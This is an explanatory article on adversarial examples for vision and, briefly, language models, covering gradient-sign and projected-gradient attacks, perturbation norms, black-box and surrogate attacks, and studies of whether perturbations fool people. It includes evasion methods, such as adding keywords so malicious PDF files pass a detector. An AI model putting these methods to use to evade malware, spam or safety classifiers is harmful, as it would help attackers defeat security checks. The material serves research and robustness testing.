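# Adversarial examples as functional and security tests for vision and language models

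## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input constructed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition network labelled correctly and added a speckle pattern too faint for a person to see. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

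Photographs are the most studied case, but researchers have since built adversarial examples for text, speech, video, malware scanners and network-intrusion detectors. Engineers care about them because they want to know whether a model does its job, while security specialists want to know whether somebody could benefit from making it fail. Both groups find the inputs in much the same way, using only a little mathematics.

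### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input to an image classifier is a row of numbers, typically the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers. The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, written θ. The classifier uses the image x and the weights to compute a score for each label, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and returns the label with the highest probability.

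The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.05 when the probability is 0.95 and about 3 when it is 0.05.

To lower the loss during training, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, called backpropagation, can also produce the gradient with respect to the input. The weights then stay fixed and each pixel value gets a rate, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. Anyone who wants the classifier to fail can use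 these rates to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes starting with a picture of an airplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" goes up, and pushing the picture slightly that way.

A classifier makes errors because it learns from a limited number of samples. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) compares the trained classifier to a map that divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. Training places the borders only approximately, and the classifier mislabels inputs that fall between a learned border and the true one. Ordinary test images may seldom fall there.

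### Two definitions

OpenAI's article defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same definition and points out that the input need not be special in any way, as long as an adversary supplied it. It also observes that much of the research has used a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is made by slightly changing an input that the model had handled correctly. The change is called the perturbation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), falls between the two. It requires a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, but sets no limit on the size of the modification.

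Two cases show how far the definitions diverge. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and can try to evade an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or re-filming it from a television screen. Viewers clearly see the alteration but do not mind it, so the stream is an adversarial example in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. In the other case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed images of random noise by one step along the gradient and got a classifier to report an airplane with at least 50% confidence. The starting images were not correctly classified pictures, and none of the classifier's available labels is correct for noise.

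The narrow definition is popular largely because it lets testers reuse existing labels. If a perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same after the change, a tester can alter ten thousand labelled photographs and count the errors without asking anyone to look at them again. But the change must actually preserve the label. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that a person who paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign has made a yield sign, so a classifier that labels it "yield" is right. In malware detection, the corresponding condition is that the altered file must still run and do its damage.

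An adversarial example can be defined as an input deliberately constructed to make a model err. In most experiments, it is a slightly changed version of an input the model got right.

### From spam filters to the panda

Adversarial examples are older than modern image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work from 1988 and two 2004 papers on spam filters. Those filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. A spammer can evade such a filter by disguising words that suggest spam or adding words that suggest legitimate mail. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, many people then came to think that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade.

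*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) describes a general method for attacking any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input. If a positive score means "malicious", the attacker starts from a malicious sample and takes small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Whenever a step takes the sample beyond a maximum distance from the starting point, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues first used the method to alter a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7. They then applied it to malicious PDF files, which a detector recognised by counting keywords in the file's structure. Because removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF, they only allowed additions. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear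 detector almost every time.

Neural networks looked much more secure in the same experiment because the search often stalled, a problem that has caused trouble ever since. Far from the border between the two classes, a network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that the networks were secure.

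Also in 2013, and independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example". They asked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f return a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

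Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. This worked for every network and every sample they tried. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels a column of visibly different pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

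They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits, and the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable for people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### Maximising the loss within a budget

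Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and looked for the smallest change. One can also fix the size of the change and look for the worst outcome, which suits a test better, because every model then faces the same allowance. The allowance is the perturbation budget, ε, and the problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a measure of size, usually an ℓp norm. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the ℓp norm is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not a true norm, counts how many values have changed. The table compares two perturbations of an image with 10,000 pixel values.

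| Measure | Meaning | Every value changes by 0.01 | One value goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 10,000 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large by the ℓ2 norm, but one is a hundred times as large as the other by the ℓ∞ norm. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attack a test permits. An ℓ0 budget of 1 allows the one-pixel attacks described in *Adversarial Examples*, a chapter of an online textbook, whereas a small ℓ∞ budget rules them out but allows a faint change everywhere. ℓ∞ budgets often appear as fractions such as 8/255, meaning that each value may change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no such distance perfectly measures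 what looks similar to people.

The loss of a deep network is far too complicated to maximise exactly, but over a short distance a straight-line approximation may do. Write g₁ to gₙ for the entries of the gradient at x. Then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do, so it is possible to maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Put together, these choices give

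x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on the panda. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Only the signs count in choosing the perturbation: a pixel with a slight influence moves just as far as a pixel with a strong one, since an ℓ∞ budget makes no saving by leaving it alone. Under an ℓ2 budget the pixels do compete for a shared allowance, and the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

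The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label t, so it computes the loss for t instead of y and steps in the direction that decreases the loss rather than increases it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions and gives the targeted one as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). Targeted attacks are more demanding because the model must produce one specific wrong label, such as "dog" for an image of a cat, rather than any label except "cat".

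One step takes a single pass of backpropagation, and it was enough to raise the error rates of 2014 networks sharply. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25. The error rate of a maxout network (a type of neural network then in favour) rose to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but they argue that it is fair for these images because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits. On small colour photographs, with ε at 0.1, a similar network got 87.15% wrong.

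The one-step method relies on the straight-line approximation over the whole distance ε. An obvious improvement is to take several shorter steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. That is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

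Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit in four steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel value reverses direction, which cannot happen in the one-step method. The name includes "descent" because the procedure amounts to descending on the negative of the loss. Biggio and colleagues had already described recognisably the same step-and-project loop for PDF files.

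Since the loss has many local peaks, the result might depend on where the search begins. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting from random points inside the budget, as many as 100,000 for a single image. The searches ended at perturbations that were far apart but had almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than projected gradient descent. They do not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods would miss. A failed search therefore does little to show that no adversarial example exists, as the PDF experiment had already shown.

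All these formulas require the gradient, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's answers. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways of working from answers alone. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. An attacker can also train a surrogate, a stand-in model whose gradient is available, and rely on transfer, the tendency of examples made on one model to work on another. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on only 100 samples labelled by the detector under attack,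 and evaded that detector almost as often as with full knowledge of it.

### Why small changes add up

Changing each pixel in a photo of a panda by one brightness step can, surprisingly, make a classifier label it a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation that does not require a deep network, and a made-up linear classifier can show how it works.

Suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total score s into a probability of class A with the logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Some weights are 0.02 and the rest are −0.02. An example from class A has a score of 1.5, so the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.82. The limit on the change is ε = 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each input may change by at most a hundredth of its range.

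The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2.0, from 1.5 to −0.5. The probability of class A drops from 0.82 to 0.38, and the classifier no longer predicts class A. The gradient-sign method produces this same perturbation, because its straight-line approximation of the score is exact for a linear classifier.

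If each input instead moves up or down by 0.01 independently and at random, the individual contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The typical total shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so here it is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The score ends up at about 1.48 or 1.52, and the probability barely changes. Flipping the answer by chance would require a shift of 1.5, which is 75 times the typical one.

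In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst-case change shifts the score by n·m·ε and the random one by roughly √n·m·ε. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the attacker could have moved the score by only 0.02. The largest change to any one input is the same in both cases, so the attacker's gain comes only from the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in real data, using a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of adversarial ones with ε at 0.25.

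Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way. Designers choose components that respond in proportion to their input because such networks are easier to train. This account fits much of the evidence. It explains why a single step often suffices and why random noise of the same size has little effect. It also explains why including gradient-sign examples in the training data cut a maxout network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of equal size left it at about 86% or higher. The account also predicts that adversarial examples should fill broad regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong label, once it appeared, did persist over a wide stretch. Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested scattered pockets, as dense among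 ordinary inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals.

The linear account does not fully explain deep networks, though. A linear classifier has one worst direction, which is the same for every input. Mądry and colleagues found many distinct harmful perturbations around a single image, nearly at right angles to one another. Some pointed against the gradient at the starting image, a direction in which the linear account would predict an improvement. The larger the perturbation, the less its direction correlated with that gradient. Biggio's flat regions depart from linearity in a different way. The local gradient there gives an attacker almost no useful information, although adversarial examples exist a little further away.

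The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights keep their average size as inputs are added. If their average size falls in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the shift does not grow. A model's fragility therefore depends on the weights it learns, not just on the size of its input. The drop to 17.9% supports this, because different training made a network with the same kind of nearly linear parts considerably more resistant, at least to the one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not account for all of the maxout network's mistakes, and rival explanations focus on the features that models learn from their training data.

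A tester can use an adversarial example in a functional test or a security test. Suppose a car's sign-recognition system labels a photograph of a stop sign "yield" after a change that no driver would notice. In a functional test, this counts as an error whether or not anyone would attack the car, and a fixed set of test photographs could easily have missed it. A security test starts from a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. The tester therefore has to say who would want the car to run the sign, whether that person could alter what the camera records, and whether an easier method would work just as well. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing scenario in which those rules apply. They treat other reasons for studying adversarial examples separately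 and recommend different metrics for them.

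## What "unchanged to people" means

The change in an adversarial example is usually described as making no difference to people. This can mean that people cannot tell the altered image from the original, that they would still give it the same label, or that the change does not affect their judgement at all. Someone might notice a faint speckle on the panda but still call it a panda. If pressed, the same person might find the speckled panda slightly more gibbon-like than the clean one, in which case the change has affected their judgement without changing the label.

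A test that reuses existing labels only needs the labels to stay correct. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, stress that an adversarial example does not have to be imperceptible. If it did, there could be no adversarial examples for people, because anything that changes a person's answer also changes what the person perceives.

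### Telling the images apart

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice that an image has been perturbed. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed those with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 with some consistency. The usual budget in tests on small colour photographs is 8/255, so the perturbations in those tests are often visible.

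A budget is only a rough guide to visibility, however, because ℓp norms compare images pixel by pixel. For example, a grey-scale picture of 224 × 224 pixels might be black on its left half and white on its right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one pixel in each row between black and white. Hardly anyone would notice, yet the ℓ∞ distance is 1, which is the largest possible and about 32 times a budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √224, or about 15, whereas changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 7. If the picture consisted of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift would change every pixel. By any ℓp norm, the shifted stripes would be as far from the original as a black picture is from a white one.

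Two images at the same distance from an original can also look very different. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same ℓ2 size, the bird looked unchanged. The ℓ2 norm adds up the squared changes without regard to where they are, so it cannot distinguish the pineapple from the noise. The ℓ∞ norm has a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 and makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, although random noise of that size has no meaning. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

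A norm that measures appearance badly may still be useful to a tester who only wants to preserve labels. In the slides of *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow compares several norms by finding the closest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25, as in the early gradient-sign experiments, gives an ℓ2 distance of 7, so an ℓ2 budget that allowed this noise would also allow turning the 7 into the 9. The same two digits are 0.996 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because at least one pixel changes from almost blank to almost full ink. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 thus allows the same noise but rules out that change.

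Tramèr and colleagues define a distance that always matches human labels as one that places every image closer to all images in its own class than to any image in another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the images. Anyone who had it could store one labelled example of each class and correctly label every new image by finding the nearest example.

### Giving the same label

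Most tests on photographs assume, without checking, that a small perturbation preserves the label. Tests on text need other safeguards, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption for images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "horse" and "ship". They had trained a network to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, the network still classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly, the best result at the time. It misclassified the other 2,629.

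Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled all of these images. The three people also marked each answer as high or low confidence, then labelled the same photographs without the perturbations. On average they did 25% worse on the attacked versions, and each did at least 21% worse. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This implies they gave the original label to about 64% of the images that had fooled the network, compared with 44.12% for GPT-4.

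Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the team needed a rule for deciding which images still fitted their labels. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of the network's apparent errors. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, and the image often clearly showed an object of that class. The rest of the invalid images no longer showed anything recognisable. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

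These numbers are rough, since there were only three people and all of them worked on the project. The estimate for people is also an upper bound, because they might have mislabelled some of the 7,371 images they never saw. The attack targeted only the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The study does show that the network's 73.71% understates its performance, because a classifier that agrees with people about the invalid images cannot score 100% by the original labels.

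The problem probably gets worse as networks become harder to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others, which found that adversarial images mislead people more easily if they are generated from a network trained to resist attack. A meaningless speckle can fool an ordinary network, but a perturbation that fools a more robust one is more likely to add something people can see, even when both perturbations stay within the same budget.

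*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar result for another defence. Attacks within 8/255 that fooled the model also "not infrequently" changed what people saw. The note gives no count, but presents the overlap as evidence that the model's perception is remarkably close to people's.

Shared errors on some images do not show that a model and a person categorize images in the same way, though. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four classifiers trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used an image generator rather than perturbing photographs, and adjusted its inputs until two of the classifiers confidently disagreed about the picture, one choosing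 "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because two of them disagreed on every picture and a person could agree with only one. A single classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others did, but none did so. Reznik and colleagues also tried 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These matched people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for people matching one another. Training against small perturbations had evidently not given the classifiers the same category boundaries as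 people.

### When the label changes and the answer does not

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label changes. For example, it may still answer 3 after someone alters a 3 until people read it as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. They call the usual kind, in which the answer changes but the correct label does not, sensitivity-based.

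The researchers worked with the handwritten digits of MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist large perturbations. For each digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes and looked for the one closest to the original. It then used this image as a guide for changing the digit within the budget. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

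Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change succeeded if at least 70% of the people who judged the digit agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%. When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55%, typically by altering about 25.

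Tramèr and colleagues then tested these digits on a network whose designers had proved that it would correctly label at least 87% of test digits after any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. Its labels matched the ones people gave the altered digits on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it treats a digit's original label as the right one even after the change.

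An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits they relabelled at a budget of 0.3, while a network trained with projected gradient descent at the same budget agreed on none. As the training budget grew, networks became steadily harder to fool with ordinary adversarial examples but worse at recognising when a digit's label had really changed.

This trade-off arises because ℓp norms don't match how people see images. For any digit, there is some smallest change that makes people read it as another digit. A network that ignores only changes below that size can still go wrong on larger ones that people would disregard, such as a shift by a pixel. But if it also ignores larger changes, it will miss some that alter the digit. No ℓp budget separates the harmless changes from the others, although a single budget could if the distance matched human labels. *A New Kind of Adversarial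 Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the model's answer the same although people no longer see the original content. The paper treats it as an open question whether a model that resists small perturbations is also less prone to this failure.

Ordinary test scores give little warning that a network is too insensitive to changes in its input. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the test set contains few of the borderline shapes that would expose the problem. A network can also rely on patterns that happen to hold in the dataset. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good predictor within MNIST, and perturbations of up to 0.4 do not disturb it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the robust networks closer to people's answers, but those trained to resist large perturbations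 still did worse than an undefended network.

The budgets in these experiments were about ten times as large as 8/255, so the percentages do not apply to typical tests on photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that try to make CIFAR-10 classifiers resist perturbations of 32/255, although an earlier study had found that 25/255 was enough to fool human labellers reliably.

### Swaying people's choices

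People may keep the same label and still respond to a perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer from networks to people, as they do between networks. They couldn't compute the gradient of a human brain, so they made each perturbation on ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to work on a network outside the ten. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image away from its centre, as the human eye does. The image classes were paired as cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the change on the screen.

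Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes. Some images had a perturbation towards the wrong class. Others had the same perturbation turned upside down, so that the amount of noise was the same but it no longer lined up with the picture. The upright perturbation misled two networks kept back for testing between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down one changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers.

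People also made more mistakes with the upright version, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes than for the other pairs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and reports that errors rose by four to nine percentage points.

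Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the upright perturbation steered people towards a particular class or only covered up useful parts of the picture. They included trials in which both answers were wrong. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, they showed an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog", using a slightly larger budget of 40/255. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbation did steer them towards it.

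The effect depended heavily on the short viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues found that people generally gave the original label when they had no time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a limit, people misclassified 13.5% of images with the upright perturbation and 8.9% of those with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may come from noise hiding important parts of the animal.

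Their main experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. In each of three experiments, about 390 people looked at two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, then chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most informative experiment, the photograph belonged to neither of the two classes being tested. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People sometimes had to pick the more cat-like omelette and sometimes the more truck-like one, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture could not produce the right answer to both questions.

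In all three experiments, people's choices shifted slightly in the direction of the perturbation, and the shift grew with the budget. At 2/255, people in the omelette experiment followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. These perturbations therefore preserve the label for people but still influence their choices.

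Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring patches, with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. When asked which of two perturbed images looked more like the target class, people tended to choose the one from the self-attention network. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges.

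Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead tested whether people can guess what a machine will answer. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to work out what those answers were. Most of the pictures came from earlier attacks designed without human vision in mind. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's 74% of the time. For all eight experiments, the table gives the share of people and the share of images for which agreement with the network was above chance.

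| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| the same patterns | network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| the same patterns | all 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| the same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | all 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images like television static | choose the image that fits a label | 81% | 100% |
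| 100 altered handwritten digits | any digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with noise in one corner | network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages are easy to misread as accuracy. They give the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, whether only slightly more often or almost always. Veerabadran and colleagues cite later work by Dujmović and others, who argue that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the task. Many of the pictures were also not photographs with small changes.

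Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the objects. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, where a person knows that the cloud looks like a dog but isn't one. A standard classifier cannot make this distinction because it has to return one of its labels whatever the picture shows. This restriction may partly explain why its answers seem strange.

How a question is asked can also hide what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied recordings that a speech-recognition system transcribes as commands but that people reportedly hear as noise. In earlier work, no listener had been able to write down the words. Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with easier tasks, each with 100 people. Listeners could tell the recordings from versions played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple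 sums. They had understood some of the speech although they could not transcribe it.

### Bananas and crocodiles

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that none of this amounts to an adversarial example for people. Their standard, for people and networks alike, is that a tiny perturbation must be able to change the label of an arbitrary image to any class chosen in advance. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, they made a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation of this size could make a person see a crocodile in that photograph. They argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that such small changes cannot move an object's outline very far.

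Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the perturbations used by Elsayed and colleagues were more than arbitrary noise to people. But Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. People got only about 75% of the unperturbed images right, and the two classes in each pair were closely related. Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish between anticipating a network's mistake, as Zhou and Firestone's participants did, and making the same mistake.

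They describe an experiment that would change their minds, in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" while looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with a budget of 0.01. The study by Veerabadran and colleagues, published later in 2023, meets some of these conditions. Its smallest budget is just under 0.01, it includes unrelated classes, and it has no time limit. But it asked participants which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat, which they could answer without believing that either picture showed a cat.

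Some of the CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson's study did mislead people into choosing a wrong label. But those images are only 32 pixels wide, the budget was about three times as large, and any wrong class counted. In Gaziv's study, as Bartoldson and colleagues report it, perturbed versions of detailed photographs misled people even when they had extra time. The perturbations were small in the ℓ2 norm, but the conjecture uses a different measure, and a change that is small in ℓ2 can still be very visible, as the pineapple shows.

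The conjecture therefore stands, but it has not been tested severely. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial examples for people exist. A person's answers vary from one trial to the next, depend on what came before, and give an attacker no gradient to follow. All these experiments used perturbations from attacks on networks, which could affect people only by transfer. Elsayed and colleagues mention that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks do not help to find. The early attacks on malware detectors also failed against neural networks until the attackers improved their search.

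Comparisons between people and networks must also allow for the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda image, even with only two labels to choose from. But they point out that many versions of that perturbation are too faint to change any pixel on a monitor. Even when pixels do change, the eye has limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast, whereas a network receives the exact value of every pixel. If the eye can't detect the perturbation, we learn nothing from the person's correct answer about how the brain recognises pandas.

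Researchers can make the comparison fairer by using noise that people can see, as Zhou and Firestone did, or by limiting what the network receives, as Elsayed's experiment did with a blurring layer. In an informal check on a picture of a cat, a perturbation towards "dog" looked less dog-like to people when the researchers made it without that layer. Such precautions matter when testing whether networks and people recognise objects in similar ways, but much less in a functional test, where a model that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong even if people get the answer right only because they can't see the noise.

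## Adversarial examples in text

The gradient methods for images depend on inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as a pixel going from 0.500 to 0.501. Words can't change this way, since no word lies a thousandth of the way from "film" to "movie". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A program can compute the gradient with respect to these vectors, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that belongs to no token. An attacker therefore has to replace whole tokens and search among the possible replacements.

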